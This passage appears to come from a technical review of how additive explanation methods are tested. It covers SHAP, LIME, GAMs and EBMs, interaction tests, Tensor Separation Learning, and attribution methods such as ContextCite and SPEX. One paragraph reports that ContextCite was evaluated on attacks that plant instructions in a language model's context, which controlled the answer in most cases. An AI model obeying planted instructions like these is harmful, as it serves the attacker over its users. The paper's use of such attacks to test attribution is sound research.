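| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO credit data, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO credit data, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
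| Boston house prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's errors were near zero, as Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem predicts for models without interactions. The other methods' errors varied widely, even between two models of the same data.

A method's total could also match the prediction well while its individual contributions were wrong. On the FICO GAM, the rank correlation between how well a method's total predicted the output and how well the method recovered the terms was just 0.2, though the comparison covered only four methods.

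### How the study handles interactions

As tested, none of the five methods gives a separate contribution for an interaction, so Carmichael and Scheirer group terms that share a feature and compare totals for each group. If a model has terms for x1, for the pair (x1, x2) and for x3, they add the method's contributions for x1 and x2 and compare the total with the sum of the model's first two terms. They compare x3 separately.

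This avoids penalising a method for lacking pair entries, but it also means the test can't check how the method divides an interaction. In the earlier example f = 2a + b + 2ab, all three terms belong to one group, so the test checks only the total. For the input (−1, +1), the Shapley values of −3 for a and 0 for b would pass, but so would 100 for a and −103 for b.

Carmichael and Scheirer recognise that large groups make the test too easy, and they report a second score for how closely the features in an explanation match those in the model's terms, where 1 is a perfect match. SHAP and LIME scored 0.97 on COMPAS but 0.66 on the FICO data, so the COMPAS comparison was much closer to a term-by-term check.

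The grouping also changes what SHAP's errors mean. The groups share no features, so the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Exact interventional Shapley values for the features in a group always add up to that group's output minus its average, however those features interact. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so exact values would have no error in this test.

SHAP's errors must therefore come from estimation or from the adjustment for averages, not from the way Shapley values split interactions. Kernel SHAP's linear model fits perfectly when there are no interactions, so a few sets of known features are enough, but otherwise the result depends on which sets the software samples. Carmichael and Scheirer also replaced the full data with 100 cluster centres, which can change the average of a curved function.

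### Errors that come from different definitions

Partial dependence may have scored badly mainly because its curves include the model's average output, which the true contributions leave out. Suppose a GAM has a constant of −2 and two terms that each average zero, and in some case the terms contribute +0.2 and −0.2. The partial dependence curves have exactly the right shape, but their heights in that case are −1.8 and −2.2, so the cosine distance from the true contributions is 0.90. Subtracting the average output of −2 from each height would remove the error.

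Carmichael and Scheirer correct SHAP's values for averages but describe no such correction for partial dependence. They mention that some curves had the right shape but the wrong height. The errors of 0.821 and 0.795 are therefore weak evidence that partial dependence gets the shapes of a GAM's curves wrong.

LIME has a different problem. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply its coefficient by the feature's value to get a contribution. This works for a term such as 3x, but not for a curve, because the slope of a curve gives the effect of a small change in the feature, not the term's value. If the term is x² and x is 2, the true contribution is 4. The slope there is also 4, so multiplying even a perfect local slope by x gives 8.

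A test can also define importance in a way that makes correct Shapley values look wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, lower one feature by a small step and use the resulting drop in the output as its true importance. If the model is 3x and the step is 0.01, this importance is 0.03 for every x. The Shapley value also describes the model correctly, but it is zero when x is average and grows in magnitude as x moves away from the average.

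Some of the errors are real failures, though. One feature in the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in an area. In the additive network, MAPLE missed this feature's effect entirely, and LIME recovered only its average level. Centring can't fix this, because it can't turn a flat line into a curve that rises or falls.

On the Boston data, some of shapr's error is expected because observational Shapley values spread credit over correlated features. The features in the 2,000 formulas were independent, so the exact observational and interventional values would be the same, and shapr's larger errors there must come from estimation.

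### An EBM trained on a health survey

Random formulas may not resemble models that people use. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on an EBM trained on a 2022 US health survey. The survey covered 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom reported having had a heart attack.

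They compared ten models: two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, an EBM, a neural network and two tabular foundation models (pretrained networks that can predict on a new table without further training). They scored the models with the ranking measure from the earlier comparison of GAM algorithms, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

With all 39 features, every model scored about 0.89. Two of the features, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, can be consequences of the heart disease that the models were supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The best model, a foundation model called TabICL, then scored 0.8440, the EBM 0.8430 and the worst model 0.8395. TabICL took 19 minutes to process the data for 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

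Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using only questions asked in both years. Each model's score fell by less than 0.002. An EBM trained separately on the 2023 data had similar curves to the original EBM's. So the EBM was a realistic choice for this task as well as a model with known terms.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested the attribution methods by comparing each method's ranking of the features with the EBM's own importances. They used Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

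| Method applied to the EBM | Samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME | Any number tested | About 0.63 | 81% |

The samples are probably the people whose predictions each method explained. A feature's overall importance is the average size of its contributions, and an average over 25 people is noisy. KernelSHAP therefore improved mostly because sampling error fell, so the improvement is little evidence of how accurate each individual explanation was.

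Sampling error can't explain LIME's result, because more samples didn't help. LIME's top ten features also included only about six of the EBM's top ten. LIME defines a contribution differently, which may explain part of the gap. The setup may also have widened the gap, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues coded categories such as US states as whole numbers. If LIME treated those numbers as quantities, it would have assumed that the categories had a meaningful order.

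They also applied TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, to an XGBoost model and compared the result with the EBM's importances. Agreement levelled off at 0.884, even with 10,000 samples. TreeSHAP may still have described XGBoost correctly, because the two models could rely on different features even though their predictions were very similar, especially when features were correlated, such as weight and body mass index.

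### Assigning pair importances to single features

The EBM has pair terms, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues do not explain how they mapped these onto single features for the ranking. Their mapping can affect the score even if the attribution method makes no errors.

Suppose the model is 2a + b + 2ab + 1.5c, where all three features are independent and equally often +1 or −1. The average sizes of the terms are 2 for a, 1 for b, 2 for ab and 1.5 for c.

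| Measure of importance | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the pair | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | a, c, b |
| Give each feature half the pair's importance | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | a, b, c |
| Average size of exact Shapley values | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | a, c, b |

Exact Shapley values would have a τ of 1 if the answer key ignored the pair, but only 0.33 if it split the pair's importance. Without knowing how the key treated the pair, a reader can't tell how much of KernelSHAP's remaining gap in the survey is error.

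### Deleting and editing the sex terms

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also edited the EBM's terms to reduce a difference between men and women. SHAP values for XGBoost can't be edited in this way, because they describe the model's outputs and are not parts of the model.

At a threshold meant to detect at least 85% of heart attacks, the EBM detected 75% of those in women and 89% of those in men. The edits changed the term for sex and every pair term that included sex. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. Specificity is the share of people without a heart attack that the model classified correctly.

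| Version of the EBM | Detection gap, in points | False-alarm gap, in points | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8 | 14.1 | 67.9% |
| Sex terms halved | 4.1 | 4.2 | 67.0% |
| Sex terms deleted | 4.3 | 6.4 | 64.8% |
| Terms edited, with a separate constant for each sex | 1.0 | 0.7 | 66.4% |
| Original, with a separate threshold for each sex | 1.3 | 0.7 | 66.3% |

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude from the third row that proxies for sex account for most of the disparity, but deleting the sex terms may instead have overcorrected it. Halving the terms reduced the detection gap by 8.7 points. If deleting the other half had a similar effect, the gap would have reversed to about 4.6 points in women's favour. That is close to the reported 4.3 if the table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. The false-alarm gap fits the same pattern.

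The version with the smallest detection gap doesn't ignore sex either, because a separate constant for each sex is a sex term. The constant works much like a separate threshold, which is why the last two rows are so similar. But both changes widened the gap between the sexes in the share of positive results that were correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

### From additive models to models with interactions

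SHAP's success on a GAM is good evidence that the software works, but not that a list of SHAP values describes a neural network well. Shapley values can mislead when they divide the effect of an interaction among features. A GAM without pair terms has no interactions, so the test doesn't cover this case.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a feature's effect when the other features keep the person's own values with its effect when they take values from other people. In an additive model the two effects are equal. In other models, the rest of the features may strengthen the effect, make it redundant, switch it off or reverse it, and a single number can hide these differences.

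Across eight real datasets and six kinds of model, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values acted differently. The percentage depends partly on how large a difference counts as relevant. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, the part of smoking's effect that came from interactions changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

*InstaSHAP* recommends training a GAM on the same data before relying on SHAP. SHAP can generally be trusted if the GAM easily matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions; otherwise, users should be wary. As with surrogates, matching predictions is better evidence than matching accuracy. In the health survey, logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model's accuracy, so complex interactions had little room to improve predictions. KernelSHAP's results on that survey are therefore weak evidence about tasks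 where interactions matter more.

Failure on an additive model is more informative than success, once differences in definition have been ruled out. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) say that their test can identify poor methods but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models. A method that misses a feature's curve when nothing interacts with that feature has failed at the easiest version of its task, because interactions would make the task harder.

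An analyst can use the same test to choose an explanation method's settings. Carmichael and Scheirer warn that people may adjust settings such as LIME's kernel width until an explanation "looks right". An analyst could fit a GAM to the same data and check which settings recover its curves, which would at least rule out some bad choices before explaining the opaque model.

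## How to test whether a model is additive

SHAP values add up to the prediction whether or not a model has interactions. So to find out whether one number per feature can describe a model, an analyst has to look for interactions in the model itself.

### The double difference

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Checking this takes four runs of the model. The analyst picks two values for one feature, a and a′, and two for another, b and b′, keeps all the other features fixed, and calculates

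f(a, b) − f(a, b′) − f(a′, b) + f(a′, b′)

The first two outputs give the effect of moving from b′ to b when the first feature is a. The last two subtract the effect of the same move when the first feature is a′. In an additive model the two effects are equal, so the double difference is zero for any choice of values. In the running example, f = 2a + b + 2ab, the two effects are +6 and −2, so the double difference is 8.

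A single result that is clearly not zero proves that the model isn't additive. If the result is zero, the two features may still interact at other values, or only when a third feature changes. The analyst should therefore check every pair of features (45 pairs for ten features) at many values and with many settings of the other features.

A variant tests all the features at once. The analyst takes two cases, changes each feature of the first case on its own to its value in the second, and adds up the resulting changes in the output. In an additive model, the total equals the difference between the two cases' outputs. The test needs only p + 2 model runs for p features, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel, so the analyst should repeat it for many pairs of cases.

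The double difference is harder to interpret when features are correlated. If a and b always agree in the population, two of the four inputs never occur, and the double difference of 8 has no bearing on any prediction the model will make there. It still describes the model, and it would matter if the population changed.

Correlation can also lead a model to learn an interaction that the data-generating process lacks. Suppose the outcome is a² and b is almost equal to a. A model that has learned the product ab will predict about as well as one that has learned a². The double difference correctly detects the interaction in the model, but an analyst would be wrong to report it as a fact about the world. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious. To discourage them in tree models, they favour splits on features that the tree has already used.

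### Variance shares and the H-statistic

A double difference describes only four inputs. To summarise a whole population, an analyst can fit a flexible additive surrogate and calculate the share of the output's variance that the surrogate fails to explain. For f, with all four inputs equally common, that share is 4/9. The test requires fitting one surrogate. Like the surrogate's fidelity, the share depends on the population, and it can fail to reveal an interaction when features are correlated.

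Ferrere and colleagues measured how much of the output of several trained models they could reproduce using main effects and pairwise interactions together. Across four families of models, R² was above 0.8 on every dataset, so interactions among three or more features and estimation error together made up less than a fifth of the variance. This doesn't show how much the pairwise interactions contributed.

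The H-statistic of Friedman and Popescu shows which features interact. For features j and k it is

H² = Σ [F_jk − F_j − F_k]² / Σ F_jk²

F_j and F_k are the partial dependence curves of the two features, F_jk is their joint partial dependence surface, and all three are centred to have mean zero. The sums run over the cases in the data. If the two features don't interact, the surface is the sum of the curves and H is zero. For f, H² is 4/9, the same as the variance share, because f has no other features.

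In models with more than two features, H² can differ greatly from the interaction's share of the output's variance. One example is the model 10c + 0.1ab, where the three features are independent and each is equally often +1 or −1. H² for a and b is 1, its maximum, because a and b affect the output only through their product. But that product accounts for just 0.01% of the output's variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when only influential interactions matter.

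The small denominator probably explains a failure that *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes. On data from a known formula, the H-statistic for a boosted-tree model missed the true interaction between x1 and x2. It gave the highest scores to two pairs of features that the formula doesn't use. When two features have almost no effect, a little fitted noise can make the ratio large.

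The H-statistic takes a lot of computation. Calculating the joint surface at each of 1,000 cases, averaging over all 1,000 each time, takes a million model runs for one pair of features. To estimate how large H would be by chance, Friedman and Popescu fitted an additive model, created artificial outcomes by adding its shuffled errors to its predictions, retrained the full model on those outcomes and recalculated H. They repeated this ten times in each of their examples, which meant ten extra trainings per example.

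Those trainings are necessary only for a claim about the data, since a model that has learned an interaction from noise still uses it.

With the retraining, the method worked well on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, eight of which mattered. It found the one three-feature interaction and the one separate two-feature interaction, and no others. On house prices in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, it found that the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio.

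Correlation between features can make the H-statistic miss an interaction. If a and b always agree, the product ab equals 1 in every case, so centring removes it and H is zero, even though the double difference of f is still 8. Accumulated local effects, which *SAILS* (2026) describes as respecting correlations, average the effects of small changes around real cases. This avoids most of the unrealistic inputs that partial dependence relies on, but it also reveals little about how the model behaves away from real cases.

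### Interaction order in trained classifiers

Bordt and von Luxburg measured how many features the terms of a trained model typically involve. They decompose the model into the terms behind its interventional Shapley values, then average the number of features per term, giving larger terms more weight:

order = E[Σ |S| × |f_S|] / E[Σ |f_S|]

Here |S| is the number of features in a term and |f_S| is the size of its contribution. Ignoring its constant, a GAM without interactions has order 1. The terms of f have contributions of size 2, 1 and 2, so its order is (1×2 + 1×1 + 2×2)/5 = 1.4.

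The study compared a GAM, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common outcome among the most similar training cases. The four datasets covered incomes, commuting times, credit risk and iris flowers. The classifiers varied widely in how much interaction they used. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. But the nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high interaction order and tended to be less accurate than the GAM. Many of its interactions therefore came from how it makes predictions rather than from useful patterns in the data.

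One of its predictions about commuting shows how the order can get so high. The largest single-feature term was 0.25, one of the pair terms was 0.068, and one of the four-feature terms was −0.0135. Ten features allow 10 single-feature terms but 210 four-feature terms, so the four-feature terms can together outweigh the single-feature terms even if each one is small.

To decompose one prediction exactly when the model has ten features, you need the expected output for each of 1,024 sets of known features. At 5,000 samples per set, that takes about five million model runs, and each additional feature doubles the number. Small terms need even more samples. In the commuting example, one pair term was +0.0059 with 500 samples and −0.0025 with all 133,549.

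If the features are correlated, the order also depends on the choice between interventional and observational values, as the Shapley values themselves do.

### Benchmarks of additive and unrestricted models

Comparing accuracy takes much less work than any of these tests. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) compares models on six datasets. The table shows the best result in each group, excluding the paper's own model. Housing is scored by root mean square error and Year by mean square error. The other four scores measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

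| Dataset | Better scores are | Additive | Additive with pairs | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Lower | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Year | Lower | 85.09 | 79.01 | 76.21 |
| MIMIC-II | Higher | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III | Higher | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income | Higher | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Credit | Higher | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.981 |

Restricting the model to be additive barely increased error on Income and Credit. On Housing, the best additive model had 26% more error than the best unrestricted one, and adding pairwise interactions closed about 70% of that gap.

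Larger comparisons also find small average differences. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either GAMs or neural networks, though GAMs did particularly well on smaller datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a spline GAM with pair terms on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 for regression and 7th of 32 for classification without tuning. It did less well without the pair terms, and adding three-feature terms brought no significant improvement in early trials.

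An average over datasets can hide large exceptions. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) compares BART, a sum of trees that can each combine several features, with a neural additive model limited to interactions between pairs of features. The neural additive model had slightly less error on the Abalone data (2.06 against 2.20) but more than twice as much on the Servo data (0.80 against 0.34), where interactions among three or more features matter.

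A GAM's performance also seems easier to predict for numerical outcomes than for yes-or-no ones. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable models on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, consistently performed best. In classification, the models had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance about which model to choose.

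### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

If a GAM matches an unrestricted model's accuracy, the data can be predicted well without interactions, but the unrestricted model may still use them. In the 2026 heart-attack study, ten models with very different structures had almost the same accuracy, so accuracy couldn't show which of them were close to additive.

Two models with the same accuracy can also make different predictions for many people. If each is right about 90% of applicants, their predictions could differ for up to 20%, because each could be wrong about a different 10%.

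Noise makes accuracy even less sensitive to missed interactions. Suppose the outcomes contain noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a GAM is exactly right except in one case in a hundred, where an interaction makes it wrong by 3. Its root mean square error is 1.04, compared with 1 for a perfect model. Few people would worry about a 4% gap, even though the GAM's explanation would be badly wrong for those cases.

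Friedman and Popescu's simulated data show the same effect. Against the noisy outcomes, the additive model had an error of 0.61 and the full model 0.49. Against the true function, which is known only because the data were simulated, the errors were 0.43 and 0.18. The additive model's error was therefore only about a quarter higher than the full model's on the outcomes, but more than twice as high on the true function.

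Models can also diverge outside the training data. For each dataset, Dimitriadis and colleagues searched for a connected region that was hard to predict from the remaining cases, removed it, trained models on the rest, and tested them inside the removed region. R² fell less for their GAM with pairs than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. On the treasury dataset, it fell by 0.10 for the GAM and by 1.35 for LightGBM.

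The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets accounted for over 60% of the total, and the median was 0.12. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of additivity, because the GAM uses smooth curves and LightGBM uses steps. It does show that a similar ranking on a standard benchmark is weak evidence of how two models will treat unfamiliar cases.

### Additive on which scale, and in which features?

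Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two risk factors, 2% of those with only the first, 3% of those with only the second, and 6% of those with both. In percentage points, the double difference is 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the risks are not additive. On a log scale it is zero, because the first factor always doubles the risk and the second always triples it. In log-odds, the scale most GAMs use for yes-or-no outcomes, it is about 0.02.

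Logarithms and log-odds nearly agree only when the risks are small. If the four risks were ten times as high, they would still be additive in logarithms, but the double difference in log-odds would be 0.44.

All these descriptions are correct, but they suit different decisions. "The first factor doubles the risk" is true for everybody. A clinic that can remove the first factor from only 100 people should still choose people who also have the second, because removing it lowers their risk by 3 percentage points instead of 1. An analyst therefore has to run the tests on the scale the explanation uses.

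A change of scale can't remove every interaction, though. No link function makes f additive, because the effect of b changes sign with a.

Additivity also depends on the list of features. If the analyst adds a third feature, c = ab, then f becomes 2a + b + 2c, which is additive. But changing a also changes c, so the contribution 2a no longer gives the effect of changing a.

New features can help if they mean something to the reader. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) describes the dominant interaction in the Californian house prices, between latitude and longitude, as closeness to the coast. With distance to the coast as a feature, one curve could express much of that interaction. In the extreme case, a model whose only feature is a black box's output would be perfectly additive but explain nothing.

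### Tensor Separation Learning

Liu and Hiabu propose a model that multiplies functions of single features instead of adding them. A single product is often too simple, so Tensor Separation Learning builds its prediction in stages:

1. Fit the difference between two products to the outcomes. Each product contains one function per feature, and every function is positive everywhere.
2. Build each function as a series of steps, choosing the positions of the steps as a decision tree chooses its splits.
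3. Repeat this on resampled data, discard versions that are too unlike a reference version, and average the rest.
4. Fit another difference of products to the remaining errors, then readjust the weights of all the products together.

A model built from products of curves can show effects that partial dependence hides. Liu and Hiabu generated data from x1² × x2 × (1 + x3), where 1 + x3 averages to zero. The partial dependence curve of x1 is flat because its effects cancel across the values of x3. The x1 curves in the model's products clearly show the x1² shape.

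They tested the method on 27 regression datasets against EBMs, shallow trees and an older model that also sums products. It was the most accurate of these interpretable models on five datasets and in the top three on 17. The older model was the most accurate on 13 and the EBM on five. The table gives root mean square errors from a single split of each dataset.

| Dataset | EBM | Up to 2 stages | Up to 10 stages | XGBoost |
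|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 1,136 | 624 | 369 |
| Californian house prices | 48,866 | 54,558 | 49,376 | 44,971 |
| Red wine quality | 0.599 | 0.621 | 0.644 | 0.559 |

The social mobility result is mostly explained by the scale on which terms are added. A single positive product is a GAM with a logarithmic link, and these data are additive on the log scale. The EBM in the comparison had to add its terms on the original scale, so an EBM with a logarithmic link might have closed much of the gap. Liu and Hiabu say that EBMs remain the stronger interpretable choice for largely additive problems.

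The model has no separate interaction terms, but a reader may have many more curves to study. Two stages contain up to four curves per feature, and ten stages up to 20. The curves also need to be read together. In the Californian model, the first stage has longitude peaks at Los Angeles and San Francisco and a latitude peak at the Bay Area. Multiplying them also gives high prices to a stretch of inland desert. The second stage subtracts these, so someone who read only the first would think the desert was expensive.

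The desert example is a good reason to doubt that a product is any less imposed on the model than a sum. A sum of products can represent any function on a finite grid if it has enough products, just as a GAM can with enough interaction terms. Both forms are restrictive only when the number of these terms is limited.

Products may also be less unique than sums. Here are two ways of writing f as a difference of two positive products.

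| a | b | f | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 15 − 10 | 27 − 22 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 − 2 | 1 − 2 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | 3 − 6 | 13.5 − 16.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 − 1.2 | 0.5 − 1.5 |

Moving a from −1 to +1 multiplies the positive product by 5 in the first version and by 2 in the second. Both versions are exact, and centring or rescaling the curves can't turn one into the other. Liu and Hiabu add that gaps in the data and noisy outcomes create further ambiguity, and call this non-uniqueness the method's main limitation.

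If the lender deploys such a model, its products faithfully describe how it calculates a prediction, as an EBM's tables do. But an analyst who fits the same products to somebody else's neural network imposes a structure on it, just as an additive surrogate would, and still has to measure how much of the network's behaviour they miss.

### Neural Additive Experts

Xiong and colleagues keep the sum but let each feature's contribution depend on the other features. Their model has several small networks, called experts, for each feature, and each expert receives only that feature's value. A separate gate takes all the features as input and sets each expert's weight. A feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the contributions.

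Training adds a penalty, with strength λ, for differences between the experts of the same feature. With a very large λ, a feature's experts all give the same output, so the gate no longer matters and the model becomes an ordinary GAM. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of the variance in each contribution that the feature's own value explains, averaged over the features. A GAM scores 1. On the Housing data, they found:

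| λ | Additivity score | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ to 1 removed some of the model's departures from additivity with almost no increase in error, so those departures contributed little to its accuracy. Making the model fully additive raised the error by 29%, which is good evidence that interactions matter in these data. How much of that increase comes from losing the interactions is less certain. Conventional GAMs reached lower errors, of 0.56 to 0.57, so the heavy penalty itself accounts for some of the increase.

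At λ = 0.1, the model was nearly as accurate as XGBoost on Housing, with an error of 0.451 against 0.443. On Year, its error was 78.66, far lower than the best additive model's 85.09.

Each feature has one plot, which shows upper and lower limits on its contribution to any prediction. The limits hold because a weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest expert. For longitudes between −120 and −119, the limits are far apart because that strip includes both coast and inland areas. However, the reader can no longer look up a contribution from the feature's value. Two houses at the same longitude can get different contributions, depending on the gate, which the plots don't show.

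The model also has to assign each interaction to particular features. A Neural Additive Expert could represent f in any of these ways, shown here for the input (−1, +1). The scores apply when all four inputs are equally common.

| Where the product 2ab goes | a | b | Total | Additivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to a | −4 | +1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| All to b | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0.60 |
| Half to each | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.65 |

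The three versions make identical predictions, so they fit the data equally well, although the penalty may steer training towards one of them. The additivity score therefore depends on how the model divides its interactions as well as on the function it computes. Correlation can also inflate the score. If a and b nearly always agree, a's value almost determines the product, so a contribution that depends on both will look as though it depends on a alone. A double difference on the model's final output avoids both problems because it doesn't use the contributions.

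## Additive explanations of language and image models

An analyst first has to divide a prompt or photograph into pieces that can be present or absent, as with LIME, whereas a loan application is already a list of features. The pieces can be words, sentences or documents in a prompt, and patches or recognisable objects in an image.

How the input is divided into pieces affects whether an additive explanation can work. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the praise into criticism, so the effect of "fails" depends on whether "never" is there. If the analyst treats "never fails" as one piece, the explanation no longer needs an interaction between the two words, but it can't show their separate effects.

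The analyst also has to decide how to remove a piece of the input. Common choices are to delete text, replace it with a placeholder or blur part of an image. All of these can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

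### ContextCite

ContextCite explains which parts of the supplied context led a language model to write a particular answer. It usually treats sentences as the pieces:

1. Take the context, the question and the answer that the model gave.
2. Make copies of the prompt, keeping each sentence of the context with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to log-odds.
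4. Fit a linear model that predicts these log-odds from which sentences are present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.
5. Report each sentence's weight as its score.

The result is an additive surrogate for the model's behaviour on one prompt. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 altered prompts for a context of 98 sentences. This was enough because most answers depend on a few sentences. The number of altered prompts needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

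Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. For the linear datamodeling score, they remove random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities of the answer. A result of 1 means that the totals put the altered prompts in exactly the right order. Only the order counts, so doubling every sentence's score would not change the result. For the other measure, they remove the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls.

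The two measures test the scores on different prompts. With 98 sentences, almost every random copy keeps between 34 and 64 of them, so a good rank correlation shows that the scores work when about half the context is missing. Removing the top few sentences tests the scores on prompts much closer to the one the user wrote.

On two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite with 32 altered prompts matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. It predicted the effects of removals less accurately when the pieces were single words rather than sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

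Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on attacks that plant instructions in the context, where the cause of an answer is known. In one experiment, the attack controlled the answer in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of those. In another, ContextCite attributed a refusal to summarise an article to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. They list this as a failure, but the model refused to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so ContextCite may have been right.

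### When two sentences carry the same fact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when several sentences contain the same information. Suppose two sentences each state the fact needed for an answer, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if both are missing.

| Sentences kept | Actual log-odds | Linear model | With a pair term |
|---|---|---|---|
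| Both | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| First only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The best linear model gives each sentence a weight of 4. A reader would expect deleting the first sentence to make the answer less likely, but it would change nothing. The rank correlation is still 0.82, and the linear model explains two thirds of the variance in the log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the scores against altered prompts not used for fitting, which would reveal part of the problem.

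Removing one sentence at a time from the full prompt would give both sentences a score of zero. These scores are also correct, but they measure something different. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all of these one-at-a-time effects. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that attribution methods can look comparable but measure different things.

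A low score can also mean that the model had already learned the fact. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked passages before and after a model was trained on the relevant facts. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They call such scores unfaithful, because a passage supports the answer whether or not the model has learned its content.

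This criticism depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the model gives the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly describes the passage's effect on the model. But the score doesn't measure how well the passage supports the answer, so a system that discarded low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence a user needs to check it. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual fidelity measures can't detect this problem, because they also work by removing text.

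### How SPEX finds groups of words

A pair term would fix the example of the two sentences, but a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and 152,096 groups of three. SPEX avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter and that those groups are small.

It expresses the model's output as a sum with one coefficient for each group of pieces. The coefficient is added if an even number of the group's pieces are missing and subtracted if an odd number are. In the example above, the constant is 2, each sentence has a coefficient of 2, and the pair has a coefficient of −2. These are the purified terms for a population in which each piece is missing half the time.

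To find the large coefficients, SPEX works as follows:

1. Choose sets of removals that mix the unknown coefficients into a limited number of sums. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one.
2. Repeat the removals with certain pieces switched between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of pieces in its group.
3. Use the pattern of sign changes to work out which pieces the group contains. The switches follow an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on a noisy line, so the group can be identified even if some signs are wrong.
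4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so repeat until no more groups appear.

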